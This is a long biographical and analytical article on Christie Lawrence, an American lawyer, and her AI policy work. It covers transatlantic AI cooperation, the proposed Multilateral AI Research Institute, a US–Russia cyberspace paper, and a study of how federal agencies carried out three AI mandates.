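# Christie Lawrence: legal and policy training and work on AI governance

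## Education, posts and present position

Christie Lawrence is an American lawyer who worked on artificial intelligence (AI) policy at a federal commission and two universities before practicing law. Since 2025 she has been an associate at Kellogg Hansen, a litigation firm in Washington, D.C. She published most of her writing on AI between 2020 and 2024, nearly all of it with co-authors. It includes a report on transatlantic cooperation, a plan for an international research institute, a study of how federal agencies carried out three AI mandates, and a law review article on AI regulation.

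The most recent official record is Kellogg Hansen's biography of her, *Christie Lawrence*. In April 2026 it listed her degrees, a clerkship and a bar admission, but did not mention AI. General web and news searches show no change of post since then. Information about her AI career has to come from older biographies, which several institutions wrote at different times and have not updated since.

### Duke, the Belfer Center and the national commission

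Lawrence received a BA in public policy from Duke University in 2016, magna cum laude and with the department's highest distinction. Duke Sanford, the university's public policy school, lists her honors thesis on US–Turkish relations and the Kurdish question. Several biographies mention early jobs as a management consultant and at the State Department, but none gives dates. *Christie Lawrence*, a profile that the online service me.sh assembled from other web pages, adds that she consulted for Oliver Wyman in New York and Bangkok and also worked at the US embassy in Bangkok. None of the institutional biographies includes those details.

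She next worked for the Cyber Project, a research group at the Belfer Center, Harvard Kennedy School's center for science and international affairs. In August 2020 the Belfer Center published her report with Sean Cordey on transatlantic cooperation in AI. A second paper, on cyber conflict between the United States and Russia, came out in June 2021. The Belfer Center (2021) mentions it in its annual report, in a passage on students who had worked with the project.

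That second paper is an early piece of policy analysis and is not about AI. The editors of Russia Matters, a Harvard website, asked two teams whether Washington and Moscow could agree on "rules of the road" for cyberspace, and kept the teams from communicating while they wrote. Lauren Zabierek, Lawrence and Miles Neumann wrote the American half, and Pavel Sharikov wrote the Russian half. *US-Russian Contention in Cyberspace* (Zabierek, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021) defines such rules as actions in cyberspace that both sides agree not to take, to prevent war, damage to systems, injury and death. The American team reviewed the literature and interviewed 11 experts, some of them current or former US officials who stayed anonymous.

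They concluded that an agreement would serve both countries in the long run but was out of reach for the moment. Their case for an agreement relied on NotPetya, a data-destroying attack in 2017 that Western governments attributed to Russian state hackers. It mainly targeted Ukraine but spread to more than 60 countries and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. It also hit Russian companies, so even the attacker had a reason to want limits. But they thought the two countries' near-term political goals were diametrically opposed. They listed five preconditions for talks: fixed procedures, negotiators of suitable rank on both sides, standards for deciding who was behind an attack, a shared idea of proportionate retaliation, and "costly signaling", meaning steps that a side would take only if it was serious. They argued that a ban on certain attacks against critical infrastructure could go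 ahead without a treaty.

Sharikov objected to the preconditions and wanted the United States to be more open to dialogue without them. He was also more worried that a cyber incident could escalate into armed conflict, but the Americans hesitated to call that likely because there had been no significant real example. Eleven interviews cannot settle such a disagreement, and the editors called the paper exploratory. In later writing on AI regulation, Lawrence returns to the underlying question of whether a desirable rule is also workable.

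By the time the paper appeared, she had spent about a year at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that Congress had created to advise on AI and national security. It published its final report in March 2021. Biographies give her title as director for research and analysis. She probably did not run the department, because NSCAI's *Final Report* lists her among 29 people under that heading, without individual titles, and *Christie Lawrence*, a speaker's biography from ITIF, the Washington think tank that hosted her at a webinar on AI and defense in March 2021, calls her "a Director". Only me.sh gives exact dates. It lists a fellowship from May 2020, then the director's post from September 2020 to July 2021.

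*Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research*, a May 2022 white paper by Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, lists her subjects at NSCAI as international AI cooperation, technology-related foreign policy and development, international technical standards, and intellectual property. She also worked on the commission's first recommendation for a Multilateral AI Research Institute (MAIRI), a center that the United States and allied countries would jointly fund and govern.

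### Studying law and public policy together

Lawrence explained why she studied law in April 2024 on Stanford Legal's *AI in Government and Governing AI* (2024), a podcast episode that Stanford Law School taped before a live audience during its admissions weekend, where she had once sat in the audience as an admitted student. In her earlier policy work, she felt she "had to defer to the lawyers" on many questions. She gave two examples, both from areas she had handled at NSCAI. If the United States wants to work with France, Germany and the United Kingdom on using AI to prevent pandemics, someone has to know what the partners' differing data rules allow before any project can begin. Intellectual property regimes also differ, and it was an open question whether an AI system could be an "inventor", which a patent application has to name.

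Lawrence completed two degrees in 2024, a JD (the standard American law degree) from Stanford and a master in public policy (MPP) from Harvard Kennedy School. Students in a concurrent program must be admitted to each school separately, and they receive a degree from each. The schools let some of the work count towards both degrees, so a three-year JD and a two-year MPP usually take four years instead of five.

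Lawrence probably began the Harvard degree before the JD, though no source gives the order. ITIF already listed her as a candidate for both degrees in March 2021, while she was at NSCAI. On the podcast three years later, she was in the third year of the JD, so she would have started law school in autumn 2021. This order would also explain why the Belfer Center counted her work for the Cyber Project with that of its students.

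Stanford RegLab's *Christie Lawrence* covers her early law school years in the most detail. She interned with the federal prosecutors of the Southern District of New York, where she worked in two units, one for criminal civil rights cases and one for cybercrime and complex fraud. As a student at Stanford, she was co-president of the Law and Technology Association, the AI & Law Society, and the National Security & the Law Society. Of the biographies, only me.sh mentions a summer at the law firm Morrison Foerster.

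According to Kellogg Hansen, Lawrence was a lead editor and member editor of the student-run *Stanford Technology Law Review*. She was also a member of the Juelsgaard Intellectual Property and Innovation Clinic, where law students work for real clients under a teacher's supervision. She joined a project advising the Department of Labor on AI partly through the clinic. Kellogg Hansen also reports that she received her JD with Stanford's highest distinction for pro bono work (unpaid legal service), and that at Harvard she held the John F. Kennedy Fellowship and several fellowships in foreign policy.

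She also won Stanford's John Hart Ely Prize for Outstanding Performance for her work in a policy practicum, a course in which students work on a live policy problem. Hers concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. It was probably *Restoring Net Neutrality (808Q)*, a Stanford Law School course in which students worked with the law professor Barbara van Schewick. The course aimed to put arguments before the Federal Communications Commission when two of the four sitting commissioners had called restoring net neutrality a high priority and the course organizers expected the fifth seat to be filled soon. According to me.sh, she has received other honors, including a best-paper award at a 2023 conference on AI, ethics and society and two undergraduate prizes at Duke.

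### HAI, RegLab and Daniel Ho

Most of Lawrence's AI research in these years was with two Stanford organizations. One is the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which works on AI across the university's disciplines and runs a policy program. Lawrence was a research assistant there, and Stanford HAI's *Christie Lawrence* lists two white papers: the MAIRI proposal and an assessment of how far the government had carried out its AI laws.

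The other is the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab, or RegLab, which works with government agencies on data science and AI. Daniel E. Ho, a professor of law and political science, founded it around 2019 and directs it. He is the senior figure in most of what follows. He also has a role at HAI. The 2022 white paper lists him as an associate director there, and Stanford now lists him as a senior fellow.

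Ho said on the podcast that RegLab's purpose was to help agencies that were falling behind a technology they would have to both use and regulate, because "government cannot govern AI if it doesn't understand AI." He cited a survey in which fewer than one percent of people with AI doctorates considered a career in public service. His main example of the lab's method came from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which wanted to use machine learning to find tax evasion. Tax returns do not record race, so RegLab spent about a year working out how the IRS could test such a system for racial disparities. Applied to the agency's existing audits, the test showed that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at about three to five times the rate of others, and differences in underreporting explained little of the gap. Ho stressed that the disparity came from the old selection system, not from any new AI. The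 IRS later announced an overhaul of its audits around the earned income tax credit, a benefit for lower-income workers.

Lawrence described regular lunches at which Ho and other professors brought law students together with computer scientists. She supported Ho's work on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the White House. She had no part in the study Ho mentioned.

RegLab's biography of Lawrence is badly out of date. It still describes her as a second-year law student and "Nonresident Affiliate", but the podcast introduced her in 2024 as a third-year student and RegLab Fellow. It also omits the degrees, the clerkship and the move to private practice.

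### A federal post in 2024?

A more serious discrepancy concerns the last months of law school. According to me.sh, Lawrence began a job in January 2024 "at the Office of Management and Budget in the Office of the Legal Adviser" of the State Department. No such office exists, because the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) is part of the White House and the Office of the Legal Adviser is the State Department's legal office. The profile may have merged two student placements, or it may be wrong.

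On the podcast that April, just before describing advice to the Department of Labor, Lawrence said that she was speaking in a personal capacity "and not on behalf of any federal entity." Someone with a post at either agency would have good reason to say this, but so would a student who was about to discuss that advice and had helped with a federal advisory committee. The post should count as unconfirmed, because no official source confirming it has been found and neither Kellogg Hansen nor Stanford Legal mentions one.

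OMB tells federal agencies how to carry out executive orders, which are binding written instructions from the president, and does the same for many statutes. In 2023 President Biden signed a long order on AI which, according to Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025), directed OMB to issue guidance on how the government buys and uses AI. OMB had issued an implementation memo by the time of the podcast. If Lawrence was at OMB in early 2024, she worked in the office responsible for the kind of implementation that her research with Ho had examined, which would slightly change how to interpret her optimism about the order on the podcast.

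Executive orders last only if later presidents keep them. President Trump signed a new one in January 2025. Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* notes that in April OMB replaced the Biden-era guidance with two memos, one on agencies' use of AI and one on buying it. Much of the federal policy that Lawrence discussed as a student has since changed.

### Clerkship and practice

After graduating, Lawrence clerked in 2024–2025 for Judge Richard G. Taranto of the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. A clerk researches the law for a judge and helps draft opinions, usually for a year. Most federal appeals courts cover a region, but the Federal Circuit hears cases from the whole country on particular subjects, mainly patents but also international trade, government contracts, federal employment and veterans' benefits. Two years before she arrived, the court held in *Thaler v.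 Vidal* that only a human being can be an inventor under US patent law, which settled one of the questions Lawrence says drew her to law school.

She joined Kellogg Hansen in 2025 and was admitted to the District of Columbia bar in 2026. General searches turn up no AI publication or public AI policy role under her name since 2025, though a more targeted search might find one. *Between Niti and Nyaya*, a November 2026 paper on AI governance, cites the 2023 study of federal agencies that she wrote with Ho and Isaac Cui, a fellow law student.

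## Proposals for international cooperation on AI, 2020–2022

Lawrence's first publications on technology policy were about international cooperation. Between August 2020 and May 2022 she co-wrote a report arguing for closer cooperation on AI between the United States and the European Union (EU), the American half of a paper on rules for cyberspace, and a design for MAIRI, the research institute she had already worked on at NSCAI. The proposals grew more specific over time. The transatlantic report makes 25 recommendations across the whole field, while the MAIRI plan describes a single institution in detail, including who would choose its chair.

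### The United States and the European Union

Lawrence and Sean Cordey based *The Case for Increased Transatlantic Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* on interviews with a few specialists and more than 260 documents from December 1997 to June 2020. In the executive summary, which the Belfer Center published online, they argue that the two sides of the Atlantic were already working together on AI, but too little and too unsystematically.

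Their best evidence is their own count of projects in Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding program for 2014 to 2020. The United States took part in the program more than any other country outside the EU, but American partners appeared in only 2 percent of its AI-related projects, 4 percent of its machine learning projects, and 12 percent of its projects on deep learning, a branch of machine learning. These figures depend heavily on how projects are classified, which may explain the gap between 2 and 12 percent. They still support the narrower point that a scientific partnership of more than 40 years had not carried over to AI.

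Lawrence and Cordey gave three reasons for cooperating more. Joint research would serve the "global good" by improving human welfare, economic growth and security. Democracies acting together could resist attempts by authoritarian governments, above all China and Russia, to undermine them. Because the two sides share fundamental values, norms they wrote together would have more influence on the rest of the world.

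They grouped the obstacles under five headings. The first was diverging geopolitical interests: American isolationism, the EU's wish to become a third power, its resistance to treating China as an adversary, and domestic pressure to spend on COVID-19. The second was each side's priorities on security, economic advantage and ethics. The other three were practical: regulation, funding, and the data, hardware and computing power that AI research needs.

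Sixteen recommendations address these obstacles, and nine more apply to healthcare, environmental science and defense. Many are for more dialogue, staff exchanges or shared practices, which a government can accept without changing much. Others are concrete enough to test. Lawrence and Cordey suggested that the two sides agree on how researchers get access to each other's datasets in a field that EU experts considered low-risk, such as environmental science, before trying anything harder. The digital trade chapter of the US–Mexico–Canada trade agreement could serve as a model. On defense, they advised talking less about lethal autonomous weapons, on which the two sides disagreed, and more about making allied forces' systems work together. They also wanted the EU to let outside companies receive money from its defense research programs and keep the intellectual property in some joint projects.

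Ulrike Franke, a policy fellow at the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), was less confident that shared values would bring the two sides together. In ECFR's *Artificial divide*, from around January 2021, she argued that both wanted to cooperate but for different reasons. European governments mainly wanted to keep AI in line with democratic values, while the United States mainly wanted allies against China. Very few of the 21 national AI strategies that EU members had published or drafted touched on geopolitics. France's did, but it warned against dependence on American technology giants as well as Chinese ones.

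Lawrence identifies a possible commercial obstacle to cooperation on ethics, the area where cooperation looked easiest. Many EU policymakers hoped that "trustworthy AI" would attract customers worried about privacy or bias to European products. If they were right, helping its main competitor meet the same standard would weaken the EU's commercial advantage.

Lawrence and Cordey had anticipated much of this. They listed European reluctance over China among the obstacles, and their first recommendation warned Washington that "antagonistic demands alone" would not change the EU's interests. They also noted that the EU hoped to use its values to compete globally, though in the summary they did not ask whether that hope gave it a reason to hold back. They had interviewed Franke in June 2020 and cite her on European skepticism, so the overlap is not independent confirmation. Her practical advice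 was also close to theirs. She thought cooperation could begin within NATO on uncontroversial military uses of AI, such as logistics and predicting when aircraft parts need replacing.

Lawrence and Cordey disagreed more with Franke about China. They wanted a coalition of like-minded countries to counterbalance it. Franke expected little European enthusiasm for this as long as Europeans still measured themselves mainly against American companies, and the national strategies support her view.

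By 2022 the United States and the European Union had a Trade and Technology Council, which resembled the official dialogue that Lawrence and Cordey had proposed. Their report probably had little influence on its creation. According to ECFR, the press reported after the 2020 US election that the European Commission was already planning such a body.

### Rules for cyberspace with Russia

In the June 2021 paper on cyberspace, Lawrence and her American co-authors, including Zabierek, argued that an agreement with Russia was premature and that signing one then would probably hurt the United States. It could restrict American operations without any reliable way to check whether Russia was complying, and Russia could use the talks for publicity and blame Washington if they failed.

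Much of the American team's case rests on verification. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while they were enemies, partly because inspectors could count missiles. Neither the United States nor Russia was likely to let inspectors into its cyber facilities. When the United States accused Russia of an attack, it often held back evidence to protect its sources, which made the accusation easy to deny. The team therefore looked for signs of good faith that the other side could observe. For instance, Russia could close its "troll farms", and the United States could check by monitoring disinformation online. The team judged that the two countries had not yet met any of the five preconditions for talks.

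For the longer term, they recommended a formal treaty between the two countries, with Senate approval. They feared that domestic politics would undo a deal made by the president alone, and that a treaty with many parties would be too weak. They argued that the rules had to be narrow. Russia regards American support for some Russian political groups as interference, so a general ban on election meddling would be hard to agree on or enforce. A ban on hacking voting systems or altering ballots would be easier. The team accepted that both countries would go on spying, but made an exception for nuclear systems, because code planted there for espionage could be mistaken for preparation for an attack and lead to nuclear war.

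At a summit in Geneva six days after the paper appeared, Joe Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that should be off limits to attack. The United States recognizes 16 such sectors, and Lawrence and her co-authors had warned that a workable ban would need a shorter list. The two governments opened expert talks, but these ended after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

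### MAIRI: the recommendation and the blueprint

In *A Favorable International Technology Order*, a chapter of its March 2021 final report, NSCAI recommended that allies pool talent and resources at MAIRI, a center in the United States. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds academic research, would be the main government partner, and the United States would pay the start-up costs.

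The commissioners asked for relatively little money. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* lists $12.15 million a year for fiscal years 2022 to 2027, including $10 million for research and staff. A secure cloud computing system for the partners would cost another $11.3 million a year. The commissioners asked Congress in the same table for $2 billion for civilian AI research in 2022, doubling every year to $32 billion in 2026.

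Fourteen months later, Zhang, Lawrence and six colleagues published a blueprint for the institute through HAI. They argued that AI research increasingly needs expensive computing, varied data and scarce specialists, and that countries could save money by sharing them. They also cited a Georgetown University analysis of research from 2010 to 2019, which found that papers with authors in several countries were more likely to be highly cited. This is weak evidence for a new institute, since strong researchers tend to attract both foreign partners and citations. A more practical argument was that MAIRI would give allies a single point of contact, because dozens of US agencies fund research and allies often did not know which one to approach.

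The authors wanted an established American research university to host MAIRI, because building new facilities could take years. A university would also bring experts in law and social science, and it could protect the research from political interference by running the institute day to day. They cited national laboratories at several universities, including Stanford, as precedents.

MAIRI would then need its own laboratory. The authors contrasted MAIRI with the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum founded in 2020 that did not conduct AI research. MAIRI's staff would study basic questions, such as how to train models on less data, as well as applications and governance. Other researchers would visit for workshops and short residencies. To start quickly, the laboratory could rent commercial cloud computing and build its own facilities later.

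NSF would provide the money through a cooperative agreement, which is similar to a grant but keeps the funding agency substantially involved. It would oversee the institute without owning it. NSF had already used such agreements to set up 18 National AI Research Institutes in the United States in 2020 and 2021, and most were operating by the time of the blueprint. Each received up to $4 million a year, about a third of the budget that NSCAI had proposed for MAIRI.

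Once the United States had launched the institute, partner governments would share the costs in proportion to their resources. They could contribute hardware, datasets or staff as well as cash. Their representatives would sit on a governing body that set broad research priorities, and the United States would probably choose its chair at first. An independent academic committee would select the projects, so that governments could not favor particular projects.

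Finally, all members would sign a founding agreement with default rules on intellectual property, privacy, data sharing and research security. Lawrence later gave legal problems of this kind as her reason for studying law. With the rules in place, researchers from different countries could start a project without negotiating them again. Governments with conflicting privacy laws would still have to reconcile them at the outset, so the authors advised starting with a few close partners. They mentioned nine countries with suitable ties to the United States, including Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom.

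### Why the authors did not start with a federal center

The main alternative was a federally funded research and development center, which the government owns and a university, company or nonprofit runs under contract. Its great advantage is stable funding. The United States had 42 such centers, which carried out $15.4 billion of federal research in fiscal year 2020. But federal procurement rules make these centers slow to establish, and they usually need a large initial investment.

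Federal centers are also a poor fit for an international institute. Much of their value comes from access to sensitive government data, which foreign researchers might not be able to use. Their main client is always the US government, which could raise doubts about the independence of their research. Zhang and colleagues therefore preferred to begin with a cooperative agreement and consider converting MAIRI into a federal center once it was well established.

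They also looked at endowed foundations, such as those the United States runs jointly with Israel. These are cheap to administer, but research costs can outgrow the endowment. One of them, the Binational Science Foundation, had received no increase in its endowment since 1984. Even so, they suggested that MAIRI could later add an endowment to its funding.

They acknowledged that their choice gave up scale for speed, and that there was little systematic evidence of how well any of these models worked. Their comparison is most convincing on administrative questions, such as how quickly an institute could open, and much less informative about which model would produce the best research.

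### What became of MAIRI

Searches turn up no record that Congress authorized or funded MAIRI, or that the institute ever opened. The nearest later proposal in Washington is the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on February 26. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the bill would set up a coalition with US allies to cooperate on standards and build research links between scientific and academic institutions. An earlier version passed a Senate committee in 2024. Linking existing institutions is a more modest goal than opening a jointly funded laboratory, but the motive is familiar. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) presents the bill as part of an effort to strengthen the American lead over foreign rivals.

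People who want other countries to depend less on the United States have since proposed a more ambitious version of the idea. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative in November, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and computing power that cannot individually keep up with the United States and China. The plan resembles MAIRI in some ways. Members would share a few core facilities, contribute money or resources, and agree on rules for intellectual property.

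MAIRI was supposed to reinforce American leadership and was not intended to be on the scale of CERN, the European physics laboratory. Abecassis and colleagues, by contrast, cite CERN as a precedent and want members to build frontier models, AI systems at or near the state of the art. They estimate that a single leading training run will cost $6.6 billion by 2028, more than 500 times what NSCAI wanted to spend on MAIRI each year.

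They are optimistic about finding researchers. By their count, 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, though that figure includes researchers who have already left for American companies and might not return. The partnership also wouldn't be fully independent, because it would still need advanced chips, many of which American companies sell.

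## Measuring whether US agencies carried out AI laws

After MAIRI, which would have needed new money and authority from Congress, Lawrence studied AI policies that already had the force of law. With Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho, she checked whether federal agencies had done what two executive orders and a statute required. HAI and RegLab published the results on December 20, 2022, as a white paper, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*. Lawrence, Cui and Ho presented a revised version, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, at a conference on AI, ethics and society in Montréal in August 2023. One online profile lists a best-paper award for Lawrence, probably for this version.

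They wanted to measure state capacity, a government's ability to achieve goals it has already set in law or policy. People who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI can still agree that this matters, since a rule has little effect if no agency carries it out.

### The three mandates

President Trump issued both orders in his first term. The AI Leadership Order of February 2019 covered the whole economy and directed agencies to prioritize AI research, give researchers access to data and computing power, help set technical standards and train workers. Agencies with regulatory authority also had to publish an Agency AI Plan listing their powers to regulate AI and the steps they planned.

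The Trustworthy AI Order of December 2020 set out nine principles for the government's own use of AI, among them that AI should be lawful, reliable, understandable and regularly monitored. Every year, agencies had to publish an AI use case inventory, a list of the ways they used AI, excluding classified and sensitive uses. If a use conflicted with the principles, the agency had to plan how to fix it.

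Congress passed the AI in Government Act the same month, requiring OMB to issue guidance on buying and using AI and on reducing bias. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the civil service, had to create a job category for AI specialists and estimate how many each agency needed. The act also called for a center of excellence at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to help agencies adopt AI.

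### From legal text to a tracker

Lawrence and colleagues went through the three texts line by line. They recorded in a tracker every instruction that an official or agency "shall" do something, along with the responsible body, the expected result and any deadline. They sorted these requirements into three types. "Time-boxed" requirements had a deadline, for example a report due within 90 days. "Open-ended" requirements called for a specific result but had no deadline. "Ongoing" requirements had no deadline and often no definite product, for example an instruction to consider AI when setting research priorities.

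Finally, they coded each requirement as implemented, not implemented or unknown, using public evidence as of November 23, 2022. A late report still counted as implemented. A requirement with a deadline counted as not implemented if nothing public confirmed it. They used "unknown" when public reporting was missing or unclear, often because the law did not require it. In ambiguous cases, they gave agencies the benefit of the doubt.

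| Mandate | Requirements | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Order | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Trustworthy AI Order | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

These figures come from the paper's detailed tables. The main text gives 11 implemented requirements instead of 12, but that would bring the total to 44, and the 27 percent it reports matches 12 of 45. The paper excludes one other requirement in the Trustworthy AI Order because its deadline had not yet passed.

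The headline finding in both versions is that fewer than 40 percent of the requirements could be verified as implemented. That is true, but the actual share was much lower, at 27 percent. The 40 percent figure may come from the AI Leadership Order, for which 39 percent of requirements could be verified as implemented.

The implementation status of more than half of the requirements was unknown, so the study does not show that agencies ignored most of their duties. It identifies seven clear failures, all involving requirements with deadlines. This is partly a result of the coding, because little could prove that an agency had failed if a requirement had no date or definite product.

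The paper notes that agencies implemented dated requirements more often than undated ones in the two executive orders. That difference disappears once the AI in Government Act is included. Across all three, agencies implemented 7 of 26 dated requirements and 5 of 19 undated ones, about a quarter in each case. The government missed all four of the Act's deadlines. OPM had to send Congress a plan for the job category by May 2021 and create the category by July 2022. OMB had to issue a memo to agencies by October 2021, and agencies had to publish plans for following it by April 2022. Agencies could not plan to follow a memo that OMB had not issued, so all four missed deadlines trace back to OPM and OMB.

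Some of the successes were also late. A report to the president on cloud computing for AI research and OMB's memo on how agencies should regulate private uses of AI were each about 16 months overdue.

### Agency AI Plans

OMB's memo on regulation, published in November 2020, included a template for the Agency AI Plans. Agencies had to list their statutory powers over AI, the information they collected about it from regulated companies, legal limits on collecting or sharing that information, barriers that outside groups had identified, and any regulations they were considering. They had to submit the plans by May 17, 2021, and post them online.

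Neither the order nor the memo named the agencies that had to comply. The order left that choice to a White House committee, which published no list. Lawrence and colleagues asked one of its members and got no answer, so they made their own list of 41: cabinet-level departments and agencies, 19 independent regulators, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). They looked for each agency's plan at the web address where it was supposed to be, through a web search, on the agency's own site and on the government's AI website.

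They found plans from five of the 41 agencies on their list, so 88 percent had not published one. The missing agencies included the Department of Transportation, whose branches regulate aircraft and car safety. The percentage is uncertain because the list was a guess. It included small bodies such as the Postal Regulatory Commission, which the requirement might not have covered.

The plans themselves are stronger evidence. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) identified 11 statutes that directly or indirectly let it regulate AI, 32 collections of AI-related information, 10 barriers and four planned regulatory actions. One of these actions would let it pause clinical studies of medical devices. HHS had already written an AI strategy and a handbook on trustworthy AI, which probably made the template easier to fill in.

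The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 14 priority uses of AI, such as identifying patients at risk of suicide, but no power to regulate AI. The Environmental Protection Agency and USAID also listed none. The Department of Health and Human Services was therefore the only one of the 41 agencies to publish a plan that identified any authority over AI, which was the plans' main purpose.

### How many agencies published an inventory?

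The inventory requirement applied to many more agencies. Lawrence and colleagues began with a government directory of 278 agencies, then removed defense, intelligence and independent regulatory agencies, which the order exempted, and a few agencies that no longer existed, leaving 220. The Chief Information Officers Council, a group of senior federal technology officials, had told agencies to submit their inventories by March 22, 2022, and the order gave them 120 days after completing an inventory to make it public. Most inventories should therefore have been online months before the search in November.

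The authors found no inventory for 168 of the 220 agencies, or 76 percent. Some of these agencies may have broken the rule, but others may have had no AI to list, and neither the order nor the council's guidance specified whether an agency that used no AI had to publish an empty inventory.

To separate the two, they repeated the count for narrower groups of agencies. One group contained agencies with more than 400 employees. A narrower one contained large agencies known to use AI, according to a 2020 report that Ho co-wrote for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. They also counted each group twice, first treating branches such as the Federal Aviation Administration as separate agencies and then combining them with their parent departments.

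| Agencies without an inventory | Branches counted separately | Branches combined with parent |
|---|---|---|
| All covered agencies | 168 of 220 (76%) | 61 of 78 (78%) |
| More than 400 employees | 78 of 125 (62%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| Known use of AI | 23 of 49 (47%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

The bottom row is the best test of compliance because it covers agencies known to use AI, which probably had something to disclose. Nearly half of them had published no inventory. Among the other 171 agencies, 85 percent had no inventory, but many of them may not have used AI, so the 76 percent figure probably exaggerates the failure to comply.

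The narrow group was based on a list of AI uses that researchers gathered in 2019, which included some that agencies were only considering. Lawrence and colleagues rechecked the 23 parent agencies and remained unsure about two, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the International Trade Commission. Excluding them lowers the share with no inventory from 48 to 43 percent. The list probably also left out some agencies that should have reported, because the 2020 report counted only machine learning and the order defined AI more broadly.

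Measured compliance also depends on whether a department's branches are counted separately. The Department of Justice published an inventory that included AI uses from two of its 14 branches, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. It complied if counted as one department, but if the department and its branches are counted separately, 12 of the 15 did not.

The failure rate was lower among agencies that fall under the Chief Financial Officers Act, a 1990 law on financial management at major agencies. Of the 22 covered agencies in that group, 17 had published an inventory or declared that they had no relevant uses, a failure rate of 23 percent. The paper also reports this figure, but adds that the order was not limited to those agencies.

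### What the inventories left out

Some agencies left documented uses of AI out of their disclosures. Customs and Border Protection uses facial recognition to check travelers entering and leaving the country. The agency had published six privacy assessments of the system and built a public website about it, but its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, left the system out of its inventory. The Department of Housing and Urban Development declared that it had no relevant uses of AI, although the 2020 report had identified at least one.

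The Department of Energy listed 45 uses of AI, all from three of its offices. Another office in the department had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020. Some of those may have been research, which the order exempted, but Lawrence and colleagues thought the department's list was implausibly short. At the Department of Commerce, 36 of 49 uses came from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. These uneven lists suggest that some offices answered a request for information and others did not.

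A few entries were much more useful. US Citizenship and Immigration Services listed a model that predicts when the FBI will reject applicants' fingerprints. The agency estimated that the model could catch 98 percent of rejected submissions and might have prevented 42,763 extra appointments in 2020, but that staff would have to retake fingerprints in 11 percent of visits. Readers can weigh those benefits against the drawbacks. By contrast, in its entry for a system that ranks tips from the public, the FBI said only that it could test and audit the system.

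### Explaining the failures

Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of agency staff who understood AI and senior officials who did not treat the requirements as a priority. They said vague instructions made these problems worse. As evidence of the shortage, they cited an estimate that less than 2 percent of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020, compared with 60 percent who went into industry.

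The paper's evidence for vagueness is the most direct. It was unclear which agencies the orders covered. The broad definition of AI included any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task," but an exemption for AI in common commercial products could exclude a tool such as ChatGPT even when an agency used it for important work. Each agency had to decide for itself whether the orders covered it and which of its tools they covered.

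The authors made three recommendations in the conference paper:

1. Future mandates should specify which agencies and branches must comply, which uses of AI count, and what it means when an agency publishes nothing.
2. If capacity is the problem, Congress should pay for technical expertise.
3. Senior officials at the White House and in agencies should take charge of the work and use it to plan for AI, instead of treating it as a list of boxes to tick.

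The case for more resources is less certain than the case for clearer rules. The study measured what agencies published and had no data on staffing or budgets to show why one agency complied and another did not. The researchers accepted that there could be other explanations. Trump signed the Trustworthy AI Order after losing the 2020 election, so agencies may have doubted that it would last. An agency may also comply when it has something to gain, and the oceanic administration's long list could have helped it argue for more AI funding.

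Events after the white paper also complicate the diagnosis. By July 2023, at least eight agencies, including the Departments of Education and the Treasury, had posted an inventory or an explanation. All but one of the agencies known to have published an inventory in that period were subject to the Chief Financial Officers Act, which gives OMB more authority over their finances. Lawrence and colleagues took this as a sign that White House leadership matters. The postings also suggest that some agencies could have produced an inventory all along, although inventories produced quickly may not be good.

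The most serious of the objections they answered was that they could see only public evidence, and agencies may have done more in private. They replied that many deadlines had clearly passed, and that the difficulty of finding out was itself a problem because the laws were meant to increase transparency. This reply is convincing for the plans and inventories, which agencies had to publish, but less so for the many requirements whose status was unknown and that agencies could lawfully have carried out without telling the public.

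Another objection is that the study weights every requirement equally, so a minor report counts as much as government-wide guidance. The authors published the full tracker so that others could weight the items differently. They also noted that the failures included major items, such as the job category and OMB's guidance on buying AI.

They also did not compare AI with other areas of policy, and conceded that agencies might miss deadlines just as often there. They argued that the shortfall would still matter because AI is so consequential. That is a fair defense of the finding, but it does not establish what caused the shortfall. If agencies perform equally badly on rules that need no technical knowledge, hiring more AI experts would not solve the problem.

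### Reception and later checks

On the Stanford Legal podcast in April 2024, Lawrence said the response to the paper had surprised the authors. She recalled a congressional hearing about the work, citations, and thanks from officials in executive branch agencies, some of whom asked to see the underlying research.

She did not name the hearing, and several from 2023 could fit. Ho testified to a Senate committee that May. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (Ho, 2023), his testimony, urged the government to act now. He was also a witness at a House hearing on December 6 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023). The closest match by title is a House Oversight subcommittee hearing from the same year, *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?*

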